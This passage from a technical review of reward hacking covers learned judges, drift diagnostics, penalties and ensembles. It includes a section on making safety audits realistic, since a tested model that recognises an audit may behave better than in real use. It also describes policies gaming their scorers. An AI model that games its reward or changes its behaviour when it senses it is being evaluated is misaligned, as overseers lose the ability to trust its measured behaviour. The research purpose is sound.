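Sonnet and the human raters agreed that Turing-RL was more convincing than imitation alone in both settings. On Reddit, Sonnet also rated Turing-RL above the model trained for similar content, but people slightly favored that model, by a margin that could easily be chance (p = 0.61). On chat, people favored Turing-RL over both alternatives (p = 0.044 and 0.022). Of the four human comparisons, only the one with imitation on Reddit (p = 0.0095) would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple tests, so the human evidence for Turing-RL is encouraging but not strong.

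Wang and colleagues compared majority votes for 50 users in each setting, and Sonnet usually identified the real message at least as often as the human raters did. Turing-RL was the hardest model for both to distinguish from real users. The raters had to read an average of about 1,300 words per chat question and 1,700 per Reddit question, and they took about 48% longer per word on Reddit. A 50% result on Reddit could mean that the messages were convincing, or partly that raters were guessing. They weren't always guessing, though, since they picked the imitation-only model just 41% of the time.

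Sonnet is a separate model from the training judge, but it graded with the same instructions, which list specific signs of machine writing such as overused dashes, stock reassurance and numbered action plans. If the list omits a sign, both judges are more likely to miss it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator may learn to exploit the judge's blind spots and say that disagreements between judges and people need more study.

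An overall win rate can also hide differences between topics. A simulator that always fooled the judge on small talk and never did on politics could score 50%, the same as a perfect imitator. And because each comparison shows only one message from the simulator, the test would not detect that it sends nearly the same message to everyone.

In another example from the study, higher quality did not make messages much harder to tell apart from the real user's. GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-397B are far more capable than the untrained 8-billion-parameter model, but Sonnet rated them little better at passing as the user. Their messages tended to be long, hedged and recognizable as an assistant's. On Reddit, GPT-5 still scored high for covering what the real user had said, probably because its messages were long.

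### Convincing prompts in unconvincing conversations

Safety audits are a good test of whether realistic pieces add up to a realistic whole. Petri is an automated auditor, a language model that plays the user and simulates the tools to see how another model behaves. If the tested model recognizes the audit, it may behave better than it would in real use.

*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) uses a realism win rate to measure whether a judge can tell audit transcripts from real ones. The judge compares an audit transcript with many real ones, one pair at a time. The win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge mistakes the audit for the real transcript. In 50 coding audits, Petri's default transcripts won 4.6% of comparisons. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code raised this to 32.8%,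 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge.

Better materials helped much less when the scenario itself looked like a test. In audits where the model learned that it was about to be shut down, the win rate stayed near zero even with the real materials. Rewriting the scenario raised the win rate to 15.0%, and adding the real materials to the rewritten scenario raised it only to 19.3%.

A companion experiment gave the auditor a tool that writes realistic user prompts, to improve chat audits. The first prompt's win rate rose from 23% to 47%, close to the 50% expected of real prompts, but the full transcripts became no more realistic. The judge cited unrealistic user behavior in 7% of cases, down from 21%. It still recognized audits by their harmful subject matter and by stories that unfolded too neatly, which are both hard to see in a single prompt. *Who Wrote This?* notes that extra text can never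 make the best possible detector worse, and here it made the actual judge considerably better.

The judge also mistook real conversations for tests. When Kissane and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 compare real transcripts with one another, it regularly rated conversations with harmful requests as less realistic than ordinary coding sessions. A low win rate can therefore reflect an unusual subject rather than artificial text. The reference transcripts need to cover similar situations, but real transcripts of rare or dangerous situations are hard to find.

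The order of the transcripts can affect a judge model's choice almost as much as their content. Menon compared ten synthetic coding transcripts with ten real ones, placing the synthetic transcript first in some comparisons and second in others. When the synthetic transcripts came second, their win rate was 30 to 43 percentage points higher with Sonnet 4.5 as judge and 7 to 9 points higher with Claude Opus 4.5.

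Showing the judge each pair in both orders removes the advantage of either position, but it doesn't recover the information lost when the judge chooses by position. A judge that always chose the second transcript would produce a balanced win rate of exactly 50%, the same as if the transcripts were perfectly realistic. Wiliński and colleagues count verdicts that reverse with the order as ties, which at least shows how often the order changes the verdict.

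Menon also had the judges score each transcript alone, from 0 to 10. No synthetic transcript averaged higher than any real one, which implies a win rate of zero. In pairs, with the order balanced, the same synthetic transcripts still won 28% to 45% of the time with Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, and 4.4% to 7% with Opus 4.5. Kissane and colleagues' 32.8%, also from Sonnet 4.5, is within the range Menon found for transcripts that this judge could identify when it scored them alone. The rise from 4.6% still suggests a real improvement, since the same judge assessed both versions, but 32.8% may overstate how realistic the audits became.

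Kissane and colleagues found two problems with single ratings. Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently labeled real coding sessions as tests, and its ratings clustered around a few values, which makes gradual progress hard to measure. They prefer the win rate for measuring such progress, while Menon recommends using it alongside other measures.

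## Telling drift from genuine improvement

When the proxy score rises partway through a run, a developer has to decide whether to keep training. A newly fitted classifier can show whether the outputs have become more like the references, but not whether they have improved. Judging improvement requires evaluating quality at several checkpoints with measures that weren't used in training.

### Four explanations for a rising score

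The policy may be improving, it may have stopped improving because it has learned all it can from the scorer, or it may be drifting. An outside evaluator may also be wrong, making real improvement look like drift or the reverse. The table shows what to expect in each case, with a second evaluator from another model family as a check on the gold score.

| Explanation | Proxy score | Gold score | Second evaluator | Length | Diversity | KL |
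|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | Rising | Rising | Rising | May change, but the gain holds among answers of similar length | May fall somewhat | Rising |
| Improvement that has stopped | Rose, now level | Level | Level | Steady | Steady | Level or creeping up |
| Drift | Still rising | Level or falling | Level or falling | Often grows toward the limit | Often falls sharply | Still rising |
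| Faulty outside evaluator | Rising | Any direction | Disagrees with the gold score | The gold score may be reacting to it | No typical pattern | No typical pattern |

If the scorer is a discriminator, an AUC below 0.5 is a further sign that the policy has overshot the references.

The gold score and the second evaluator matter most. Length, diversity and KL also change in healthy runs, so they can prompt a closer look but can't establish whether a run has drifted. In the rubric experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues, answers trained with the weak judge became 4.1 times as long in medicine and 2.4 times as long in science. With the strong judge, they became 2.8 times as long in medicine and 1.6 times as long in science. No single threshold on length would separate the weak-judge runs from the strong-judge runs.

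Falling diversity is also an unreliable sign of drift. One measure of diversity is the policy's entropy, or how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens. In the science run where Yang and colleagues saw the gold score collapse, entropy averaged 0.295 late in training, compared with 0.347 in a run with a remedy that reduced the drift. But the image generator that Saini and colleagues trained on PickScore lost more than half its diversity while every other quality score improved.

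A large KL can accompany real progress. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduced R2M, a reward model that keeps adapting to the policy. Policies trained with R2M moved further from their starting point than policies trained with a frozen reward model, yet did better on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers. For a Llama 3 policy, the win rate was 38.2% with R2M and 30.2% without it, and the R2M policy's answers were slightly shorter.

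Quality can also fall before the KL becomes noticeable. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to answer yes-or-no legal questions, using a reward that counted only citations, legal jargon and words. Between steps 15 and 45, accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%, while the logged KL stayed below 0.01. This reward was a hand-written formula, and a learned scorer would probably not fail so quickly.

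### Why direction matters more than the gap

Suppose a gold judge is too harsh or too generous by a constant amount c, so that its score is quality + c. The change it measures between two checkpoints is

(later quality + c) − (earlier quality + c) = later quality − earlier quality

The bias cancels, so it can't change the curve's shape. Yang and colleagues therefore check whether the proxy and gold curves diverge and never interpret the size of the gap between them.

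The size of the gap between the proxy and gold scores does not reliably show whether a policy has improved. Suppose that in one run the proxy score rises from 0.50 to 0.80 and the gold score from 0.40 to 0.55. The gap grows from 0.10 to 0.25, but the policy has improved. Any proxy that exaggerates real differences in quality will produce a widening gap for as long as quality improves. In another run, the proxy score rises from 0.50 to 0.53 while the gold score falls from 0.40 to 0.37. The gap reaches only 0.16, but the policy has become worse.

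Sahoo and Shenk tried to correct for such differences in scale with a measure they call the regret gap:

regret gap = gain in proxy score − α × gain in true score

They estimated α from the first 10% of training, assuming that the two scores move together during that period. But in their run, accuracy was already falling by step 45 of 476, so the assumption did not hold throughout the calibration period. The exact size of the final value, 1.1, therefore means little, though it does show that the proxy gained far more than the true score.

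The direction of a change in gold score is informative only if the evaluation is precise enough to measure it. Suppose the change between two checkpoints varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 0.2. With 300 prompts, the standard error of the average change is 0.2/√300, or about 0.012, so a fall of 0.02 could easily be chance. With 1,200 prompts, the standard error is about 0.006, and the same fall would be convincing. Using the same prompts at every checkpoint helps because differences in difficulty between prompts then cancel out.

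### When the evaluator's errors change

The constant c is a strong assumption. RL changes how the policy writes, and an evaluator may judge the new style more harshly or more generously than the old one. What the developer measures is therefore

change in gold score = change in quality + change in the evaluator's error

If the gold score falls by five points, quality may have fallen by five points, or it may have risen by three while the evaluator began to underrate the answers by eight. The curves would look the same in both cases.

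Yang and colleagues raise this objection and respond by examining the disputed criteria and the answers, which had turned into templates. This is the right approach, and it works best if the people reading the answers don't know which checkpoint produced each one. They can judge whether the longer answers contain more useful information or just more headings.

In the legal experiment, accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions fell from 50% before training to 7%, probably because most outputs ran out of room to answer rather than because the model lost legal ability. The prompt told the model to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No", and the share of outputs that did so fell from 90% to 11%. The reward favored length, so most outputs filled the 256-token limit before reaching the final line. Of the roughly 35 outputs that did give an answer, 66% were right, compared with 56% of those that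 gave one before training.

That sample is too small to show that the model's ability survived, and on the 84-question set the same figure fell. The model may give no answer because it has learned to avoid committing itself or because it runs out of space. It is useless in either case, but the remedy could differ. Sahoo and Shenk say that a test with a larger limit would show which explanation is right.

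The measure of true reward used during training hid the collapse. It gave +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. Before training, 50% of outputs were right and 40% were wrong, for an average of 0.10. Afterward, 7.2% were right and 3.7% were wrong, for an average of 0.035. The average fell by only 0.065, even though the share of outputs with an answer fell from 90% to 10.9%. Either plain accuracy or the share of questions answered would have been a much better gold score.

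Sahoo and Shenk also designed a score for how lawyerly an output looked, to warn of excessive style. This score depended mainly on length, which the reward also favored. After training, nearly every output scored about 0.99, whether or not it was correct, so the score no longer helped identify bad answers. Sahoo and Shenk conclude that a diagnostic must be structurally independent of the proxy it monitors.

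A second evaluator should differ in method as well as in model family. Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of three models from different companies, but on the starting policy's answers each model agreed with the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria. A second model with the same rubric therefore adds little to the first. When the panel instead compared whole answers without a rubric, its choice matched the rubric-based choice in only 27.8% of comparisons, which revealed a problem that switching models would have missed.

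A good combination might be a rubric judge, another model asked for an overall preference, and people who read a small sample. If all three indicate that quality fell, a shared error is still possible but much less likely.

### Probabilities with and without the rubric

Outside evaluation is expensive. The exploitation rate, for example, requires running three frontier judges at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose the self-internalization gap, a diagnostic that uses only the policy and the rubrics. It measures how closely the policy's normal behavior resembles its behavior when given the rubric.

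To calculate it, they put each prompt's rubric in the policy's instructions and sample ten answers. They then calculate how probable each answer is for the same policy with the rubric and without it:

gap = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with the rubric)

Suppose an answer has an average log-probability of −1.0 per token with the rubric and −1.6 without it. The gap of −0.6 means the typical token is 45% less probable without the rubric. If the values at a later checkpoint are −1.0 and −1.3, the gap has narrowed to −0.3. The policy has become more likely to write, without the rubric, the kind of answer it writes when given the rubric.

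This is useful because answers written with the rubric consistently scored well with the panel. In the weak-judge medical run, they scored between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training, while the policy's ordinary answers never scored above 0.38. A closing gap therefore meant that the ordinary answers were moving toward a fairly stable, high-scoring target.

Across the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97, but two curves that both rise for most of a run will correlate strongly anyway. The location of the peak is better evidence. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel reward's peak, whereas the training judge's reward peaked at or near the final checkpoint. An error of 100 steps is not small in runs of about 475 steps, but the diagnostic did detect that the weak-judge runs had stopped improving.

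For the larger policies, the two peaks coincided at step 200 in the 14-billion-parameter model and were 75 steps apart in the 32-billion-parameter model. Across the three policy sizes, choosing the checkpoint by the gap would have lost at most 0.13% in panel reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% when choosing by the training judge. The difference is small because quality fell so little after the peak in these runs. The diagnostic would be more useful in a run with a steeper decline, but nobody has shown that it works there.

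Longer answers alone don't explain the result. In each subject, answers grew more in the weak-judge run than in the strong-judge run, but the gap kept closing only in the strong-judge run. It stalled or reversed in the weak-judge run.

The diagnostic's main weakness is that its target comes from the rubric. In the strong-judge medical run, the gap kept closing even though the panel, judging without the rubric, preferred the starting policy's answers. The diagnostic can apparently detect when the policy has stopped learning to satisfy the rubric, but not when the rubric omits something important.

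### Clues from hidden states

The policy's hidden states, the lists of numbers the network computes as it processes text, are another possible source of information. Huang and colleagues compared these states for pairs of answers and found that they were more similar, on average, when people had given both answers the same label (preferred or rejected) than when the labels differed. This gap grew in deeper layers. Answers with similar deep hidden states also tended to receive similar scores from the reward model.

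R2M feeds the policy's latest hidden states into the reward model. When Huang and colleagues replaced those states with random noise, the Llama 3 policy's win rate fell from 38.2% to 26.4%, so the states evidently contained information the adapted reward model could use.

This isn't yet a test for drift. A developer might look for pairs of answers with nearly identical hidden states but very different proxy scores, since one of the scores could be wrong. Huang and colleagues did not test this method, and it could miss serious failures because the hidden states correlate with both the reward model's scores and human preferences. If training teaches the policy to represent whatever the reward model favors, the hidden states may continue to match the scores even when both are wrong.

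### Checking the scorer before training

Some failures are visible before the first update. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, studied a form of training in which a student model writes the answers and a teacher model supplies the reward. Each token's advantage is

log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.2, the advantage is 0.69 when the teacher gives it 0.4 and −0.69 when the teacher gives it 0.1. The student learns to write text to which the teacher assigns high probability, which makes the teacher a kind of learned scorer.

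Cui and colleagues compared two teacher–student pairs on competition mathematics. Before training, they ranked each student's answers by average advantage and divided them into ten equal groups. With JustRL-1.5B as the teacher, answers in the higher-ranked groups were more often correct and closer in length to the teacher's. With Qwen3-4B as the teacher, almost none of the answers in the top group were correct, and the higher-ranked groups contained more answers that were very long, cut off or repetitive.

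Training amplified what each teacher favored.

| Measure | JustRL pair, before | JustRL pair, after | Qwen3-4B pair, before | Qwen3-4B pair, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.9% | 37.1% | 0.2% | 5.4% |
| Average length (tokens) | 11,190 | 9,720 | 1,180 | 8,160 |
| Answers cut off at the limit | 12.5% | 16.5% | 4.1% | 99.4% |
| Severe repetition | 0% | 0% | 4.2% | 38.0% |

A model that writes well can still be a poor judge of text unlike its own. The teacher, Qwen3-4B, seldom reached the length limit and showed no severe repetition in its own answers, but it gave high scores to student answers that reached the limit and were severely repetitive. The teacher's own answers therefore did not reveal this problem.

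The usual training curves showed little sign of trouble either. The loss converged smoothly in both runs, and the trained students' answers were still quite probable under their starting models. In the run that collapsed, accuracy rose from almost zero to 5.4%. Anyone tracking only accuracy would have seen a modest success, even though nearly every answer hit the limit.

Developers could apply the same check to any proxy by sampling answers from the starting policy, ranking them by proxy score, and examining quality, length and repetition in each tenth of the ranking. Length and repetition can be measured without labels, but outside mathematics somebody has to grade a sample for quality.

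The check can miss rare shortcuts. In the earlier example with three kinds of answers, 10% were good and 0.1% were confident but wrong, and the wrong ones scored highest. The top tenth would be 99% good answers and 1% wrong ones, so it would look excellent, even though strong optimization against that scorer ruins the policy. Looking at only the very highest scores would reveal the problem, because the ten highest-scoring answers among 10,000 samples would probably all be wrong.

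### Tracking the correlation with a few labels

A developer who can grade some of the training outputs can test for drift more directly, by checking whether the grades correlate positively with the proxy score. Under the earlier selection formula, average quality rises only while quality and the proxy score have a positive covariance, and their correlation always has the same sign as their covariance.

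Sahoo and Shenk tracked the correlation between proxy and true reward over a moving window of 128 outputs. In their legal run, the proxy score rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the correlation stayed near zero and ended at −0.02. This is consistent with a reward unrelated to correctness.

It is too strict to call only a correlation near 1 healthy. The important question is whether the correlation is still above zero. In the earlier example of a scorer with random noise, selection never lowered average quality, yet the correlation was only 0.71 when quality and noise varied equally, and 0.45 when noise varied twice as much.

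A window of 128 graded outputs is small for estimating the correlation between the learned score and real quality. The standard error of a correlation near zero is about 1/√128, or 0.09, so true values of 0.1 and −0.1 would be hard to tell apart. With 1,000 graded outputs, the standard error falls to about 0.03.

GRPO compares only answers to the same prompt, so the correlation should be calculated separately for each prompt and then averaged. Otherwise, if easy prompts get high scores on both measures, the correlation will be positive even when the proxy ranks the answers to each prompt at random.

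### Stopping after repeated declines

Many developers have a benchmark score at each checkpoint but no labels for individual training outputs. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes that these developers stop a run after its evaluation score has fallen at two checkpoints in a row and keep the best checkpoint so far.

Zhang and colleagues tested the rule in a simulation of a shared computing cluster. Most of the simulated jobs were RL runs with a learned reward. Quality peaked and then fell in 60% of these runs and kept improving in the rest. The rule stopped 99.3% of the declining runs and only 1.5% of the healthy ones. Of all the runs it stopped, 98.3% were declining.

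A rule that stopped a run once the training loss leveled off did much worse. It caught only 38% of the declining runs and wrongly stopped 25% of the healthy ones. The simulated loss leveled off at about the same time in both kinds.

These results show that the rule can detect a rise and fall built into simulated runs, but Zhang and colleagues did not test it on real training runs. The rule became less reliable as evaluations became noisier. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, about 91% of the stopped runs were really declining. At 0.12, 81% were, and the rule missed 30% of the declining runs.

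The rule works poorly for the mild form of drift in which quality stays flat while the proxy rises. If a flat score varies only by chance, any three successive measurements have a one in six chance of being in falling order, so the rule will eventually stop the run, but at an arbitrary point. Chance variation can also trigger the rule in a run that is improving very slowly, which is a good reason to compare averages over several checkpoints before stopping.

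Two declines also take time to observe. The simulated runs included an evaluation after every 15% of training, so the rule typically needed nearly a third of a run to confirm a decline. It saved 9.9% of the planned computation on that schedule and 24.1% with evaluations every 5%. The delay wastes computation but doesn't reduce quality, as long as the developer has saved the best checkpoint.

### Two misleading curves

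A rise in task success doesn't prove that the reward caused it. While developing *TAD*, the researchers trained one robot-control policy on rewards that were random noise. Its success rate peaked at 42% during training, compared with 26.2% for the starting policy in formal tests, which makes the noise reward look effective.

The two figures aren't comparable, though, because the policy chose its actions partly at random during training but always took the most probable action in formal tests. The researchers never formally tested the noise-trained policy, so we don't know whether it improved at all. The peak of a fluctuating curve is also a poor summary of it. In the second half of the main *TAD* run, which used the real discriminator reward, success during training swung between 42% and 77%.

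Training curves can also hide an improvement. A continuation of that run with more updates per batch had about the same success rate during training as the original, but in formal tests it succeeded 76.6% of the time, compared with 66% to 69% for the original. A useful control would be to train one policy on the learned reward and another on noise, then give both the same formal test.

The same project showed that a very accurate discriminator can be useless as a reward. In an early version, the discriminator separated the teacher's behavior from the student's with 99.8% accuracy, but the student's success rate was 25.4%, no better than at the start.

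A flat reward can be equally misleading. *Stable-Layers* (Rowles, Boss and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to split a picture into separate layers for editing, and a judge that can read images scored the results. The reward rose from about 0.70 to 0.83 over the first 100 steps and then leveled off, but quality on 480 held-out images kept improving. Over the whole run, the average number of blank or otherwise defective layers per image fell from about 1.65 to 0.4, and the score for filling in hidden parts of the background rose from 0.38 to 0.62.

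Rowles and colleagues explain that GRPO needs only differences between the candidates for one image. If all the candidates improve together, the average score can stay the same while the policy keeps learning from the ranking. Their scoring method makes a flat average especially likely, because the judge gives its final scores after seeing all the candidates side by side. A slightly blurred edge may lower a candidate's score only a little when the others have blank layers, but much more when the others are nearly perfect.

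The held-out measures were automated and covered some of the same faults as the judge's criteria, so they don't prove that people would prefer the later results. They are still good evidence that learning can continue while the reward is flat.

### Diagnosing an invented run

In this invented example, a developer trains a policy to answer gardening questions, with an inexpensive rubric judge as the proxy. At each checkpoint, a stronger judge uses the same rubrics to grade answers to 400 held-out questions. A model from another family compares each answer with the starting policy's answer, without a rubric. The developer also measures diversity, the average difference between answers to the same question.

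| Step | Proxy score | Gold score | Second evaluator, win rate | Length (words) | Diversity | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 50% | 210 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 61% | 240 | 0.57 | 3 |
| 200 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 66% | 310 | 0.52 | 7 |
| 300 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 55% | 480 | 0.38 | 12 |
| 400 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 43% | 690 | 0.24 | 18 |

The policy is almost certainly improving up to step 200. Both evaluators rate its answers higher at each checkpoint, even though the gap between proxy and gold grows from 0.04 to 0.13. Its answers also get moderately longer, but that is not a reason to stop training.

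Step 300 is harder to interpret. The gold score is 0.01 higher, which could be chance, but the second evaluator's win rate has dropped by 11 points, which is unlikely to be chance. The second evaluator may be biased against long answers, or the gold judge may be failing to detect a real decline because it uses the same rubrics as the proxy.

The developer therefore selects 40 questions on which the two evaluators disagree and gives gardeners the answers from steps 200 and 300, without saying which is which. The gardeners prefer the step-200 answer on 29 of them. They also report that many of the longer answers begin with the same general advice about soil and watering, whatever the question. Among answers of similar length, the second evaluator still favors step 200. These results and the sharp fall in diversity suggest that drift began between steps 200 and 300.

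By step 400, the gold score has fallen too, but only once. The two-decline rule would stop the run here if applied to the second evaluator's score, but not if applied to the gold score. The developer should go back to step 200, or test a checkpoint from around step 250 if one exists. If the gardeners had preferred most of the step-300 answers, the second evaluator would have been the more likely source of the disagreement, and step 300 would have been the better checkpoint to keep.

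## Ways to limit drift

Developers can limit drift by optimizing less, using a scorer that is harder to exploit, or giving the scorer new information as the policy changes. Wang and colleagues divide the remedies similarly in their survey of reward hacking. Each remedy addresses only some causes of drift, so the right choice depends on what is wrong with the scorer.

### Stopping early and staying close

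Early stopping is the easiest remedy to apply. It requires saved checkpoints and a reliable measure of quality other than the learned score. It avoids the decline in real quality after the peak but can't raise the peak. Gao and colleagues found that KL penalties didn't raise it either.

A KL penalty strong enough to prevent drift can also hold back real improvement. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with openly available models and flipped a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. With a single reward model, they needed a penalty weight of 0.2 to eliminate the decline in gold score, and that weight considerably reduced the policy's final score.

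Part of the problem is that KL charges so little for making a rare output common. Other measures of distance charge far more.

### A steeper price for rare outputs

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a reasonable proxy as one whose score correlates with true reward on the behavior of the starting policy. In a traffic simulation, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes because the two are correlated when people drive normally. But a policy trained to raise average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

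A high correlation between proxy score and quality does not by itself prevent drift. In the earlier example with plain, good, and confident-but-wrong answers, the correlation is 0.95 under the starting policy, yet strong optimization ruins the policy.

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalize the chi-squared divergence from the starting policy:

χ² = sum over all outputs y of π(y)² / π₀(y) − 1

KL averages the logarithm of π(y)/π₀(y) over the trained policy's outputs, while χ² averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1. An output that has become 1,000 times as likely counts as 6.9 in the KL average and as 999 in χ².

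Penalizing χ² reverses the incentive behind catastrophic Goodhart. In the earlier heavy-tail example, two policies gained the same 15 points. The one that relied on rarer, more extreme outputs had a KL about 500 times smaller, but its χ² was 1,000 times larger (100 million compared with 100,000).

The penalty also comes with a guarantee. Let r be the correlation under the starting policy, and measure both rewards in standard deviations under that policy. If training raises the average proxy score by Δ, then

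change in true reward ≥ (Δ − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

A shift of size χ² can move the average of any quantity by at most √χ² standard deviations. This limits how much the part of the proxy unrelated to true reward can raise the proxy score. KL sets no such limit when scores are heavy-tailed.

Maximizing the right-hand side amounts to maximizing

average proxy score − λ√χ², with λ = σ√(1 − r²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy score under the starting policy. A weaker correlation calls for a heavier penalty.

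In the three-answer example, no KL penalty weight gives an optimal policy with average quality above 0.49. With the chi-squared penalty at the weight given by the formula, the optimal policy produces about 96% good answers and 4% wrong ones, for an average quality of 0.91. Under KL, an answer's probability grows exponentially with its score. At β = 0.2, good answers become 3.9 times as common and wrong ones 580 times as common. Under chi-squared, the probability grows only linearly, so good answers become about 10 times as common and wrong ones about 43 times.

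This example suits the remedy because wrong answers are very rare at the start and the formula uses the exact correlation r, which a developer would have to estimate from graded outputs. The penalty also blocks good behavior that the starting policy almost never shows, so it works best when the starting policy is already capable.

The guarantee also doesn't rule out all proxy drift, because Laidlaw and colleagues count a run as reward hacking only if true reward ends up below the starting policy's. A run in which true reward rises, peaks and then loses half its gain would be proxy drift but not reward hacking in their sense.

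### Chi-squared against KL in practice

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five settings. In the language-model setting, a large reward model supplied the true reward and a smaller one supplied the proxy. In the glucose setting, a policy controlled insulin doses for a simulated diabetes patient, with the cost of treatment as the proxy and the patient's health as the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. The glucose figures are in thousands.

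| Training | Language model | Glucose control |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 16.37 | −72.6 |
| No penalty | 9.16 | −599.0 |
| KL, actions only | 16.81 | −73.4 |
| Chi-squared, actions only | 16.94 | −74.8 |
| KL, states and actions visited | same as actions only | −48.9 |
| Chi-squared, states and actions visited | same as actions only | −47.6 |

For the language model, either penalty prevented the collapse. Chi-squared did better by 0.13, which is less than the standard deviation of 0.27 across the KL runs, so the experiment gives only slight support for switching from KL to chi-squared. Laidlaw and colleagues also picked the best weight for each penalty using true reward, which a developer can't do. In their tests, chi-squared tended to work over a wider range of weights, and that may matter more in practice than the difference at the best weight.

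In glucose control, the choice of divergence mattered much less than whether it was applied to actions alone or to the distribution of states and actions visited. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at every step takes nearly the same actions as the starting policy, but the small differences add up until the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range. A penalty that also covers states captures this drift, which a penalty on actions alone misses.

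The two kinds of penalty are identical for a chatbot that answers once, because it has no later states to reach. They differ for an agent that works through many steps. For such an agent, the better penalty takes more computation, because estimating the divergence requires continually training a discriminator to distinguish the current policy's behavior from the starting policy's.

### Assuming the worst about the true reward

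Many different true rewards have the same correlation with a given proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the policy to do well under the worst of them. With the same symbols as before, the worst possible change in true reward is

rΔ − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − Δ²)

The true reward has a part that follows the proxy and a part that doesn't. The first part contributes rΔ. In the worst case, all the movement that the rise in proxy score doesn't account for lowers the second part.

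Suppose r = 0.8 and training raises the proxy score by two standard deviations. If χ² is 5, true reward must rise by at least 1.6 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.0, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues' bound guarantees a rise of only 0.82. If χ² is 13, the worst case is 1.6 − 0.6 × 3 = −0.2, so true reward could fall despite the same rise in proxy score.

The method first samples the starting policy to find the proxy's average and spread. Then, at every iteration, it samples the current policy, estimates Δ and χ², and uses PPO to raise the worst case. For a language model, χ² can be computed from the two policies' probabilities, without an extra discriminator.

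Across the five settings, this method had higher worst-case rewards than the method of Laidlaw and colleagues, as expected of a method that optimizes for the worst case. The more useful result is that it stayed competitive, losing little true reward in exchange for robustness. Some of the improvement came from training the discriminator more thoroughly, because the older method also did better in the worst case when Liu and colleagues gave its discriminator the same extra training.

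Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose r. They tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9 and used 0.4 for the language model. Setting r too high gives false assurance, and setting it too low keeps the policy needlessly close to where it started. The guarantee also doesn't cover outputs that the starting policy never produces, because the correlation doesn't limit how bad those can be.

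### Several reward models instead of one

Using an ensemble of reward models is an older way to make the scorer harder to exploit. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. They combined the models' scores in three ways: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

Suppose the five models score a flawed answer at 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 3.0, and all score a good answer at 1.3. The flawed answer has the higher average, 1.4 to 1.3. The good answer scores higher if each answer is instead given its lowest score (1.3 to 0.9) or its average minus half the variance (1.3 to 1.08).

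With best-of-n, the gold score did not decline at up to 12,500 candidates under either of the two cautious rules for combining the ensemble's scores. It did decline under simple averaging when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With noisy labels, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 75% over a single model. In RL, the cautious rules reduced the decline but eliminated it only when combined with a KL penalty. A penalty weight of 0.01 was enough, a twentieth of what a single reward model needed, and it had no notable effect on performance. The ensemble requires fine-tuning and running four more reward models.

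*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) reports that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because the members can share errors. If all five models in an ensemble gave a flawed answer 3.0, the lowest score would also be 3.0 and there would be no disagreement to penalize. Models that start from the same pretrained network and learn from the same labels are likely to share many mistakes.

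Newer results are mixed. Liu and colleagues tried an ensemble of five small reward models in their language-model setting and found only a limited improvement in true reward over the starting policy. But they averaged the scores, the rule that had already failed under label noise, so their result is little evidence for or against the cautious rules.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, combined reward models trained on the outputs of different policies. With models of 70 million parameters, averaging their scores was no better than using the latest model alone. With 160 million, both averaging and taking the lowest score came close to their best method, training a single model on all the labels. All these models are tiny, so it is still unclear how well ensembles of current reward models work.

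### Leaving out criteria at random

Changing which rubric criteria count toward the reward varies the scorer with less computation. Rubric Dropout, which Yang and colleagues tested in the long runs described earlier, leaves a random share of the criteria out of the reward at each training step, usually 30% or 50%, but always keeps at least three. A template that satisfies "well-organized" earns nothing for doing so on steps that leave that criterion out. The judge still grades the whole rubric in one call, so the method needs no extra judge calls.

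Every answer in a GRPO group must be scored on the same randomly selected criteria. Suppose a rubric has six equally weighted criteria, and two identical answers meet the first three and miss the rest. If one were scored on only the first three and the other on only the last three, they would get 1 and 0, and the update would favor one over the other even though they are the same. Using one random selection, or mask, for the whole group gives identical answers identical scores. Dividing by the total weight of the kept criteria then makes no difference, because GRPO's standardization cancels a divisor shared by the whole group.

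Before standardization, dropout shrinks every advantage by the same factor and adds noise. On average, the reward still favors the same answers. The noise is greatest for answers whose advantage depends on a single heavy criterion. An advantage from one criterion of weight 4 gets twice as much noise as an equal advantage spread over four criteria of weight 1. This may slow the learning of narrow shortcuts, though Yang and colleagues offer it as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

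The table shows how much dropout changed the average gold score over steps 400 to 600, in percentage points.

| Policy size | Medical, 30% dropout | Medical, 50% dropout | Science, 30% dropout | Science, 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
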